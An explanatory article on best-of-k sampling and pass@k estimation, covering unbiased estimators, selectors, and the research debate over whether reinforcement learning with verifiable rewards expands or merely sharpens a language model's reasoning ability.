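# Best-of-k sampling as a measure of test-time scaling: reporting gains with confidence intervals and what they show about capability

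## What a best-of-k curve is and how it is computed

In best-of-k sampling, a language model answers the same question k times and a rule selects the best answer. A best-of-k curve plots the quality of the selected answer, averaged over a set of test questions, against k. Researchers use these curves to show how much a model gains from extra computation when it answers. They also use them to compare a model before and after a stage of training, reasoning that a hundred attempts reveal more about it than one.

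Best-of-k curves exist because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so repeating the question yields the same answer. At higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often, and Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Pass@k* that two runs on one programming task may then differ by a variable name or by the whole algorithm. A sample is one complete answer drawn in this way.

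Drawing many samples is one form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation when a model answers rather than during training. A model can also write a longer chain of reasoning or revise an earlier attempt after feedback. The formulas below hold only for independent samples, so they do not apply to revised attempts, which depend on earlier ones.

### Base models, trained models and RLVR

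When a study compares a model before and after some training, the base model is the one that existed before that training, even if it had already been tuned. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested one open model, OLMo-2 7B, on a set of short programming problems called HumanEval. They tested it through pretraining on large amounts of text, fine-tuning on example answers, further tuning with DPO, and reinforcement learning with verified rewards. The chance of at least one correct program in k tries rose gradually during pretraining, jumped with fine-tuning, rose again with DPO and rose little with reinforcement learning. In a study of that last stage, the base model would be the one that had already gone through fine-tuning and DPO.

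Most of the dispute over best-of-k curves concerns that last kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result or coding problems with unit tests. The model generates a group of answers to each training question, and the correct ones receive a reward. The training algorithm then makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their models in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm of this type.

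RLVR maximizes the average reward of a single answer, which is the k = 1 point of the curve on the training questions. A question on which every sampled answer fails contributes nothing to training, because all the answers in its group receive the same reward.

### Three curves from the same samples

Once a researcher has k samples for every question, there are at least three things to plot.

Pass@k, also called coverage, is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over questions, whether or not anyone can identify the correct one. Selected best-of-k is the quality of the one answer a selector picks from the k samples. The selector may be a test suite, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), an AI judge or the model's own confidence. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, takes the most common final answer. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar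 and Baichoo, 2026) defines all three on the same list of questions. Its version of majority voting breaks ties at random and counts a question with no valid answer as wrong.

A made-up example shows how far the three can diverge. Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 60 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 20 multiples of 3 and 12 multiples of 5, but 4 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 28. The model answers 28 in 40% of its samples and 32 in the other 60%, where it counts those 4 numbers twice. The selector usually scores the right answer above the wrong one, but 5% of all samples give the wrong answer in a long, tidy proof, and these get the highest score of all.

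Pass@k is then 1 − 0.6^k. The selected answer is correct when at least one of the k samples is right and none is a tidy wrong proof, which has probability 0.95^k − 0.55^k. For odd k, majority voting succeeds when more than half of the samples are right.

| k | pass@k | selected best-of-k | majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
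| 25 | above 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. Voting gets steadily worse because the most common answer is wrong, and a larger vote is more likely to pick it. The selected answer improves up to k = 5 and then gets worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one of the tidy wrong proofs. This last pattern also occurs with real selectors. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that on the school mathematics set GSM8K, the selector's score kept rising with the number of samples while accuracy peaked and then fell.

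When answers are either right or wrong, selected best-of-k equals pass@k if the selector never errs. Pass@k is therefore the most that any selector can achieve from the same samples, and a selector can fall far short of it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a version of OpenAI's Codex model, with 100 programs sampled for each of the 164 HumanEval problems. With one sample per problem, the model solved 37.7% of the problems. Picking a program that passed the unit tests raised this to 77.5%, while picking the program with the highest average log-probability per token raised it to 44.5%.

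Whether more samples help majority voting depends on the gap Δ between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most probable wrong one. When Δ is positive, voting needs on the order of 1/Δ² samples to become reliable, while best-of-k needs on the order of 1/Δ if its selector scores the correct answer highest (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*). For a gap of 0.1, that is roughly 100 samples versus 10, ignoring constants. When Δ is negative, as in the counting question (0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2), more votes do not help.

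The measure comes from program synthesis. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) reported a "success rate at B", the share of problems for which a search over candidate programs found an accepted one within B trials. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to independent samples, called it pass@k, and supplied the estimator now in general use. In *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues (2021) gave the counterpart for answers scored on a scale.

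Each of these curves describes a model at a particular temperature. For one Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a larger set of samples benefits more from variety. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured success on each question for four models and three benchmarks, typically with 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question had a single best temperature, which differed between questions. An optimal mixture of temperatures beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k, but most of that advantage disappeared once they tuned a single temperature to each k. A curve drawn at one temperature may therefore understate the model's performance at small or large k.

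### Estimating pass@k without bias

Let p be the probability that one sample solves a given question. All k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the question's pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since p is unknown, a researcher could estimate pass@k by drawing exactly k samples and recording whether any is correct. This estimate is right on average but very noisy, because it gives only a single yes or no per question.

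Chen and colleagues draw more samples than the curve needs. For each question they take n samples (200 in their study, for k up to 100), count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k samples contains at least one success. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a, with C(a, b) = 0 when b is larger than a. There are C(n, k) groups in all. A group without any success must take all its members from the n − c failures, which leaves C(n − c, k) such groups. The estimate for the question is

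pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the average over questions gives the point on the curve. The same n samples serve for every k up to n.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. Any k of the n independent samples are also independent, so each group of k contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average over groups has this same expected value, even though the groups overlap.

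With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples from all ten and 56 ways to choose five from the eight failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. The plug-in estimate, a shortcut that puts the observed success rate c/n into the formula for a known p, gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672.

The plug-in estimate is too low on average, even though it matches the true pass@5 of 0.672 when p is 0.2 and two of the ten samples succeed. The number of successes, c, varies from one set of ten samples to the next. With p = 0.2, about 11% of sets contain no success, and both estimates are then zero. The unbiased formula gives 0.5 for one success, 0.778 for two and 0.917 for three. Its estimates above the true value offset those below it, so it averages 0.672 over all possible sets. The plug-in gives 0.410, 0.672 and 0.832 for the same counts and averages only 0.594.

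This happens because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises more slowly as p grows, so an unlucky set of samples lowers the plug-in by more than an equally lucky one raises it. Chen and colleagues also explain the shortfall by noting that the plug-in amounts to drawing k samples from the pool with replacement. Five draws from a pool of ten include at least one repeat about 70% of the time, and a repeated sample adds no new attempt. They found that some shortfall remains even when n is more than five times k. Because the shortfall shrinks as n grows, a model can appear to improve under the plug-in merely because someone sampled it more.

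For large n the binomial coefficients become enormous, so software computes the ratio as a product of the factors (1 − k/i) for i from n − c + 1 to n. In the example, this gives (1 − 5/9)(1 − 5/10) = 0.222, as before.

In this formula, n has to count complete, independent attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe scoring code for AI coding agents that instead sets n to the number of unit tests in a single submission and c to the number of tests passed. A submission that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, although each is a single failed attempt. In their simulation with three artificial agents, this mistake raised scores by 0.85 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

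### The estimator for graded quality

Many answers are not simply right or wrong. An essay or a medical explanation has a quality that a rater might put anywhere between 0 and 10, and the selector's score is a separate number that may or may not agree with it. The reasoning about groups of k carries over. Nakano and colleagues sort the n samples by selector score, from lowest to highest, and ask in how many groups of k each sample comes out on top. The i-th lowest wins a group when the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 samples below it, which happens in C(i − 1, k − 1) groups. So the estimate of selected best-of-k is a weighted average of the reference qualities, in which the i-th lowest sample has weight

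C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k).

The lowest k − 1 samples can never win and have weight zero.

Suppose four answers have, in ascending order of selector score, reference qualities 3, 7, 8 and 4. The selector ranks the first three in the right order but gives its highest score to the answer of quality 4. For k = 1 the estimate is the mean, 5.5. For k = 2 the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives 5.83. For k = 3 they are 0, 0, 1/4 and 3/4, and the estimate falls to 5.0. For k = 4 the selector always returns the highest-scored answer, so the estimate is 4.

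Some papers sort the samples by the reference quality itself, which assumes a perfect selector. In the example, the qualities in order are 3, 4, 7 and 8, and the curve is 5.5, 7.0, 7.75 and 8 for k = 1 to 4. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) calls this quantity max@k, while *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it best-of-k and notes that it equals pass@k for right-or-wrong rewards. Readers therefore have to check whether a "best-of-k" curve was sorted by reference quality or by a selector's score, because only the latter can fall as k increases.

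It also matters which score enters the average, because a judge may score the same answer differently on different occasions. Shah and Li (2026) show in *Holdout Best-of-N* that the highest of k such noisy scores tends to rise with k even when all the answers are equally good. To avoid this, they score each answer several times, choose the winner with some of the scores, and evaluate it with a score that was not used to choose it.

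Ties are common, since a selector that counts passed tests or gives marks out of ten assigns many samples the same score. A sorting routine still puts tied samples in some order, usually their order in the file, and the formula then gives them unequal weights for no reason. Shah and Li average the weights within each tied group. Suppose there are four samples and k = 2. One wrong answer has the lowest score, and the other three answers, exactly one of which is correct, tie for the top score. Depending on the file order, the correct answer would get a weight of 1/6, 2/6 or 3/6. Averaging gives it 1/3, which is the chance of picking it at random from the three tied answers.

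Samples with the same score can be handled together. If L samples score strictly below the tied samples and E score at or below them, the winner is one of the tied samples in a share [C(E, k) − C(L, k)] / C(n, k) of all subsets of size k. Their contribution to the estimate is this share times their mean quality. The rule reduces to the pass@k estimator when the selector's score is correctness itself. The n − c failures then tie at the bottom and the c successes tie at the top, so a success wins in a share [C(n, k) − C(n − c, k)] / C(n, k) of subsets. If the selector gives every answer the same score, the curve is flat at the mean quality of one sample.

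### What the average hides

A published curve is an average over questions, so very different sets of questions can produce the same starting point, pass@1. The table shows three imaginary benchmarks on which a model has a pass@1 of 0.5. On the first, the model always solves half the questions and never solves the others. On the second, its probability of solving a question varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. On the third, it has a 0.5 probability of solving each question.

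| k | half always, half never | spread evenly | every question at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | above 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

For a given pass@1, pass@k is highest at every k when all the benchmark's questions are equally hard for the model. It is lowest when the model always solves some questions and never solves the rest, which makes the curve flat. A steep curve is therefore evidence that the model solves many questions some of the time, but is not by itself evidence that the model is stronger.

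Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems. Chen and colleagues give three HumanEval problems that a single Codex sample solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten samples, the probabilities of at least one success rise to practically 1, 0.84 and 0.05. A hundred samples raise the probability for the hardest problem to 0.39 and make no visible difference to the easiest, so the average curve's remaining rise at k = 100 comes almost entirely from problems like the hardest one. Results also vary widely between problems when a selector chooses the answer. Sarkar and Baichoo plot the selected answer's accuracy separately for 60 mathematics questions, and the individual curves range from 0 to 1, although their average is smooth.

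Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* how hard questions shape the curve at large k. Earlier studies had found that the negative logarithm of average pass@k, which is close to the share of failures when success rates are high, falls roughly as a power law, a·k^(−b). This was odd because the chance of failing any single question falls exponentially with k, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average falls this slowly exactly when there are enough questions with tiny success probabilities, so that the density near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). The evenly spread benchmark above is the case b = 1, where the shortfall from 1 is 1/(k + 1). They confirmed the pattern with stored samples from the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. They also explained an exception in data on attempts to break models'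 safety training. The attempts on one Llama model succeeded for every prompt within the sampling budget, so there was no large group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the average, and the model's curve rose faster than any power law.

The curve at large k therefore depends on the questions for which the samples provide the least information. If a question's success probability p is well below 1/n, its n samples will usually contain no success, and we can't tell from c = 0 whether p is one in ten thousand or zero.

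Averaging also allows the curves of two models to cross. Suppose a base model solves one question with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.1, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0. Pass@1 rises from 0.20 to 0.45. But the trained model's pass@k can never exceed 0.50, while the base model overtakes it at k = 4 and reaches 0.98 by k = 32. Wang and colleagues attribute reported crossovers after RLVR to training that moves the probability of solving some questions towards 1 and lowers it for others.

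## The view that many samples reveal what a model can do

Some researchers think pass@1 measures only what a model usually does, while pass@k at large k measures the limit of its ability. A model may fail a question on most attempts because it tends to begin with the wrong method, even though it can also use one that works. If it solves the question once in a hundred independent attempts, without hints or feedback, the solution came from the model itself.

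The view implies a test for RLVR. If training only changes which answers a model tends to give, it should raise the success rate at small k but not at large k. The rate should rise at large k too if the model has learned to solve new kinds of questions, because it would solve some on which the base model keeps failing.

### Coverage over thousands of samples

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per question on mathematics and programming benchmarks and found that models could solve many problems they missed in a single attempt. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on the MATH benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one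 attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt.

A model can reach a correct final answer by luck. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school mathematics questions and judged it sound in more than 90% of cases. But those answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much stronger model than Pythia-160M.

Success at large k marks a limit on what a model can do only if someone could actually draw that many samples. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability will solve everything if it can draw unlimited samples. At practical numbers of samples, failure is still common. None of the Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

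They also found that models from the same family tend to have coverage curves of the same shape. With k on a logarithmic axis, a stronger model's curve looks like a weaker model's shifted to the left, so the weaker model needs a roughly constant multiple of the samples to reach the same coverage. Curves related in this way never cross, so if a trained model's curve crosses its base model's, training must have had a different effect from switching to a larger model in the same family.

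### Base models against their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for such crossovers in many models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that another group had trained with GRPO. They also included two trained models with strong results on AIME24. The mathematics benchmarks were AIME24 (the 30 questions of a 2024 American mathematics competition), GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad and AMC23. They ran similar comparisons on programming problems and on mathematics questions with images, where the "base" model had already been fine-tuned.

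In the mathematics tests, the models sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Base and trained models received the same prompt, with no worked examples. Most of the mathematics curves ran to k = 128, and those for AIME24 and AMC23 ran to k = 1,024. The researchers set n, the number of samples per question, equal to the largest k, so the last point on each curve depends only on whether each question had at least one correct sample.

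The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. The 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points on Minerva at k = 128. On AIME24, one trained model started almost 30 points ahead, and its base model still overtook it. The programming and image benchmarks showed the same pattern. In a smaller test of Magistral-Medium, a model near the frontier in mid-2025, RLVR added about 7 solved questions on AIME24 at k = 1 and little or nothing at large k.

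Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 questions from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH questions and on MATH500. The table gives the percentage of questions solved after different amounts of GRPO training.

| training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
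| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps of RLVR, pass@1 on Omni-MATH has more than doubled, while pass@256 has changed by only 0.8 points, or about 7 questions out of 821. On MATH500, the trained model beats the base at k = 256, as do models trained with five other algorithms. Three of those five also narrowly beat the base on Omni-MATH. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rises by 3.2 points and pass@256 falls by 4.4. These figures are good evidence that RLVR does little to improve pass@k at large k. The evidence that it lowers pass@k at large k comes mainly from the longer runs.

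Trained models give less varied answers, which could by itself explain why they fall behind the base model at large k. To check this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as random as the base model's. The trained model's curve rose slightly, but the base model stayed ahead, so temperature explains only part of the gap.

### Which questions each model solves

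Two models can have the same coverage but solve different questions, so Yue and colleagues compared which questions each model solved. They used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and its trained version, with 1,024 samples per question on AIME24 and 128 on MATH500.

| questions solved by | AIME24 (30 questions) | MATH500 (500 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| both models | 19 | 462 |
| base model only | 4 | 18 |
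| trained model only | 0 | 5 |
| neither | 7 | 15 |

The base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. A histogram of success rates on Minerva shows how pass@1 could still rise. After training, more questions had a success rate close to 1 and fewer had low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, but more questions also had no successes.

Such lists depend on where the sampling stops. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another model trained with reinforcement learning, reported four AIME24 questions that it solved but its base model failed in 64 samples. Yue and colleagues write on their project page that they kept sampling the base model, which solved three of the four within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120. This is a good reason not to conclude from 64 failures that a model can't solve a question. It applies equally to the trained model, which might solve some of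 the four questions it missed on AIME24 with a few thousand more samples.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model and is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the text's tokens. For two AIME24 questions, they sampled 16 answers from each model and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's answers fell at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model tends to write answers like them.

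Two questions are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a few decisive ones. Suppose the base model gives each of five tokens in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a thousand. The answer's perplexity is only about 3.5% higher than if those five tokens were certain, but the probability of writing the whole answer is 10^15 times lower. Low perplexity therefore shows that the base model gives most of the trained model's tokens a high probability, but it doesn't show whether the base model would make the same few choices that matter.

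The comparison with distillation is more persuasive. In distillation, a model trains on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was made this way from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its pass@k was clearly higher than the base model's at every k measured. Training the same base model with RLVR produced no such gain at large k. Pass@k at large k can therefore rise when a model learns from material outside its own samples, so the measure itself does not explain the lack of gain from RLVR.

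Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes correct answers more frequent on questions the base model can already solve, without adding new ways of reasoning. They state this more strongly in some places than in others. In the paper, they describe the trained model's ability as bounded by that of its base model. In their NeurIPS 2025 talk, they said that the gains "rarely expand" this boundary. On the project page, they deny claiming that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model, and they leave open the possibility that larger models and more training data would change the result.

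*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, where reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

### Why training might cost coverage

There is little direct reason to expect RLVR to improve pass@k at large k. If a model solves a question with probability 0.1, its pass@256 is already 1 to eleven decimal places, so raising the probability to 0.9 adds 0.8 to pass@1 but nothing noticeable to pass@256. Questions on which all samples fail have room to improve but, as noted earlier, contribute nothing to training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) concludes that most updates go to questions that already count as solved at large k, where they make correct answers more likely without increasing the range of questions the model can solve.

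This explains why the right end of the curve might stay put. For it to fall, training on some questions must make others harder. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, describes how that could happen with a mathematical model of training. In it, a language model has a fixed list of solution strategies and picks strategy j with probability w_j, which is the same for every question. Strategy j solves question x with probability q_xj, so the chance of solving question x is

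p_x = Σ_j w_j q_xj.

Let f_j be the average success of strategy j over all the questions. Training for a time τ changes the probabilities to

w_j(τ) ∝ w_j(0) · exp(τ f_j).

Strategies that work well on average gain probability, and since the probabilities sum to 1, other strategies lose it.

The first of Liu's two assumptions, exclusive specialization, is that every strategy has some questions that only it can solve. Any change in the probabilities lowers at least one strategy's probability, and so lowers success on the questions that only that strategy can solve. Under this assumption, every gain in pass@1 therefore comes with a loss on some question. Liu also gives a looser version in which other strategies may have a small chance of solving those questions.

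Even if each strategy is the best one for some question, training can raise success on some questions without lowering it on any, provided one strategy does well on all of them. Suppose there are three questions. Strategy A solves them with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.5, strategy B with 0.9, 1 and 0.5, and strategy C with 0.96, 0.96 and 1. Each is the best for one question. If training moves probability to C, taking three parts from A for every two from B, success on the first question stays the same and success on the other two rises.

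A gain on one question requires a loss on another exactly when every question can be given a positive weight such that all strategies have the same weighted total success. The model's weighted total then stays constant however training shifts probability among the strategies. If no such weights exist, some shift improves at least one question and harms none.

A loss on an easy question makes little difference at large k, so a loss on some question is not enough to produce a crossover. Under the second assumption, fine coverage, the hardest questions can be solved only by strategies whose average success is below the base model's pass@1. Training always takes probability away from such strategies, so the trained model is less likely to solve the hardest questions. Since these questions determine pass@k at large k, the base model must eventually overtake the trained one.

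Two invented benchmarks of ten questions each show the difference. The base model uses strategy A half the time and strategy B the other half, and training changes this to 80% A and 20% B. On the first benchmark, only A can solve eight of the questions, each with probability 0.8, and only B can solve the other two, each with probability 0.4. On the second, only A can solve nine of the questions, six with probability 0.8 each and three hard ones with probability 0.1 each, and only B can solve the last, which it always does.

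| k | first benchmark: base | first benchmark: trained | second benchmark: base | second benchmark: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 64 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Both benchmarks satisfy exclusive specialization, and on both, training makes the questions that need B harder. On the first benchmark these are the hardest questions, and the base model overtakes the trained one at k = 5. On the second, the success rate on the question that needs B drops from 0.5 to 0.2, but the hardest questions need A. Those become easier, and the trained model stays ahead at every k.

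Although the curves cross on the first benchmark, both approach 1 as k grows. Training in Liu's model never reduces a strategy's probability to exactly zero, so the trained model can still solve everything that the base model can. On the two hardest questions, the trained model's chance of success per sample is 0.08, compared with 0.2 for the base model, so it needs about 2.7 times as many samples to do equally well. A crossover of this kind shows that the trained model succeeds less often on hard questions, not that it has lost the ability to solve them. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise attributes crossovers to a redistribution of success across questions rather than to an absolute ceiling.

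Without fine coverage, a crossover is possible but no longer inevitable. Liu's simulations are consistent with this, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how often it happens. The main text reports no crossovers in 400 such cases, while the appendix reports crossovers in 15% of them. With both assumptions in place, all 400 simulated cases produced a crossover.

The theorem holds for this model of training, but the proof does not show whether real language models satisfy its assumptions, and Liu makes no claim about any particular one. The biggest simplification is that the strategy probabilities are the same for every question. A real model's choice of method can depend on the question, and training could teach it to use A for one type of question and B for another. Liu proves that if every question had its own probabilities, idealized training would never lower success on any question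 and the curves would not cross. Real models fall between these extremes because they share parameters across questions but can also tell questions apart.

Liu's only evidence from real models is a set of curves for Qwen2.5-7B that Zhou (2026) published in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. On Omni-MATH, the GRPO-trained model leads by 14.9 points at k = 1, 10.4 at k = 16 and 3.0 at k = 64, but trails by 0.8 at k = 256. On MATH500, the curves do not cross up to k = 256. These results fit the theory but also fit other explanations. The Omni-MATH gaps at k = 1 and k = 256 also equal those in Yue and colleagues' results after 150 steps, so the curves may not be independent evidence.

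Zhou attributes the loss to the small number of answers that training samples for each question. If a model solves a question 2% of the time, about 85% of eight-answer groups contain no correct answer. Training may then move the model away from the rare correct approach before rewarding it often enough. This explanation does not require each strategy to be the only solution to some question.

### Replacing a few of the base model's decisions

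If RLVR mainly changes how often a model takes a good path, steering the base model at a few points and letting it write the rest should recover much of the gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME questions from 2022 to 2025, training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

In their procedure, both models receive the same unfinished answer at every step. If their most probable next tokens match, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the trained model's most probable token is added to the answer. The most probable tokens differed at only about 4% of positions, but pass@1 rose to 18.4%. This rise was 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval: 77.0% to 108.6%). On MATH500, the same procedure recovered between 86% and 107% of the gain for three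 pairs of models.

Part of the effect comes from the first word. The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way was enough alone to raise pass@1 to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that such openings account for a large part of the gain from reinforcement learning and in several cases match it, but none of the openings tested on Llama-3.1-8B was effective. The results also cover only reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, and longer training pipelines may add abilities that no opening can bring out.

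In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the later replacements added another 5.2 points to pass@1 (interval 3.1 to 7.6), more than the opening did. Using the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement gave a pass@1 of only 14.7%, so the benefit came mostly from the trained model's particular choices. Simple rules could not reproduce those choices, and forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain points, as the trained model often does when it checks its work, cut pass@1 to 4.5%.

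These results support the sharpening view in that the base model wrote about 96% of the tokens and could finish a solution once it was on the right path. But the other 4% is about 250 tokens in an average answer, and each one changes the text the base model continues from. Most of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered.

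The experiment also complicates the use of pass@k to measure what training added. At k = 256, the trained model had lost its lead, solving 61.4% of questions compared with 61.6% for the base model. The combination of the two models solved 67.5%. This was 6.1 points more than the trained model (interval 0.8 to 11.0) and 5.9 points more than the base model (interval −0.3 to 10.7), though the difference from the base model could be due to chance. Randomly choosing one of the two models for each whole answer, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, solved only 61.45%.

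The trained model's curve at large k understates the value of the choices the model learned, because those choices helped more when the base model supplied the rest of the answer. Zhang and colleagues do not take this as proof that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never have reached. The combination is a third system with its own probabilities, and 256 attempts cannot show everything the base model can write.

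## The view that success after many samples can be luck

Sampling a question many times gives a model many chances to reach the right answer by accident. Most mathematics benchmarks compare only the final answer with an answer key, so a solution with a mistake in the middle still counts as correct if it ends on the right number. Critics of pass@k argue that such accidents may account for much of the score at large k.

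*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AIME 2024, a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus must be a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

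### How far guessing can go

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that ignores the question and picks one of these numbers at random is right with probability 0.001, so its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.999^k. That is 3% for k = 32, 12% for k = 128 and 64% for k = 1,024. With 1,024 random guesses per question, the program would solve about 19 of the 30 questions on AIME24. Yue and colleagues compared a trained model with its base model at the same k, and the trained model also solved 19, while the base model solved 23.

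This does not mean that the models were guessing, since a language model's answers to a question tend to cluster on a few values, far fewer than 1,024. But a little guessing could matter because the dispute is about the few questions that only one model solves. Suppose the base model writes an arbitrary number in one sample out of ten. Its 1,024 samples then contain about 102 guesses, which have a 10% chance of including the right answer. Of the 11 questions that the trained model missed, the base model would solve about one by luck, which is a quarter of its four-question lead.

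Guessing can also do better than picking answers uniformly at random, because some answers are more common than others. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) tested a baseline that ignores the question and lists the k most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set. On the 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues had used, this baseline beat every Pythia model. Yona and colleagues then read ten solutions with correct final answers from Pythia-12B, the largest of these models, and found wrong reasoning in nine. One was marked correct even though the model had derived 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5.

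Stronger models do better than the list of most common answers. With 1,000 attempts, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 97% of the problems, while guessing from the list solved 73%. Ten samples from the model followed by the 990 most common answers solved 91%, so most of the model's advantage came from its first ten samples. The list's one advantage over the model is that it never repeats an answer. Its success shows that a benchmark is easy to guess, but doesn't show that a particular model guessed.

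Hand checks of the reasoning behind correct answers give different results for different models and problems. Brown and colleagues read correct answers from a stronger model than Pythia-12B and found that most had sound reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions from Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models step by step. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were more common on harder benchmarks and persisted as the number of samples grew. They were also more common among the answers counted as successes under pass@k than among those selected by a reward model.

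### Cover@τ: how often each question is solved

One remedy is to measure how often a model solves each question instead of whether it ever does. In *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) define Cover@τ as the share of questions on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. Cover@0.2, for example, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least 20% of its samples, and Cover@0.8 raises that threshold to 80%.

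Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ. For a question with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is zero at p = 0 and has the derivative k(1 − p)^(k−1), so

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ.

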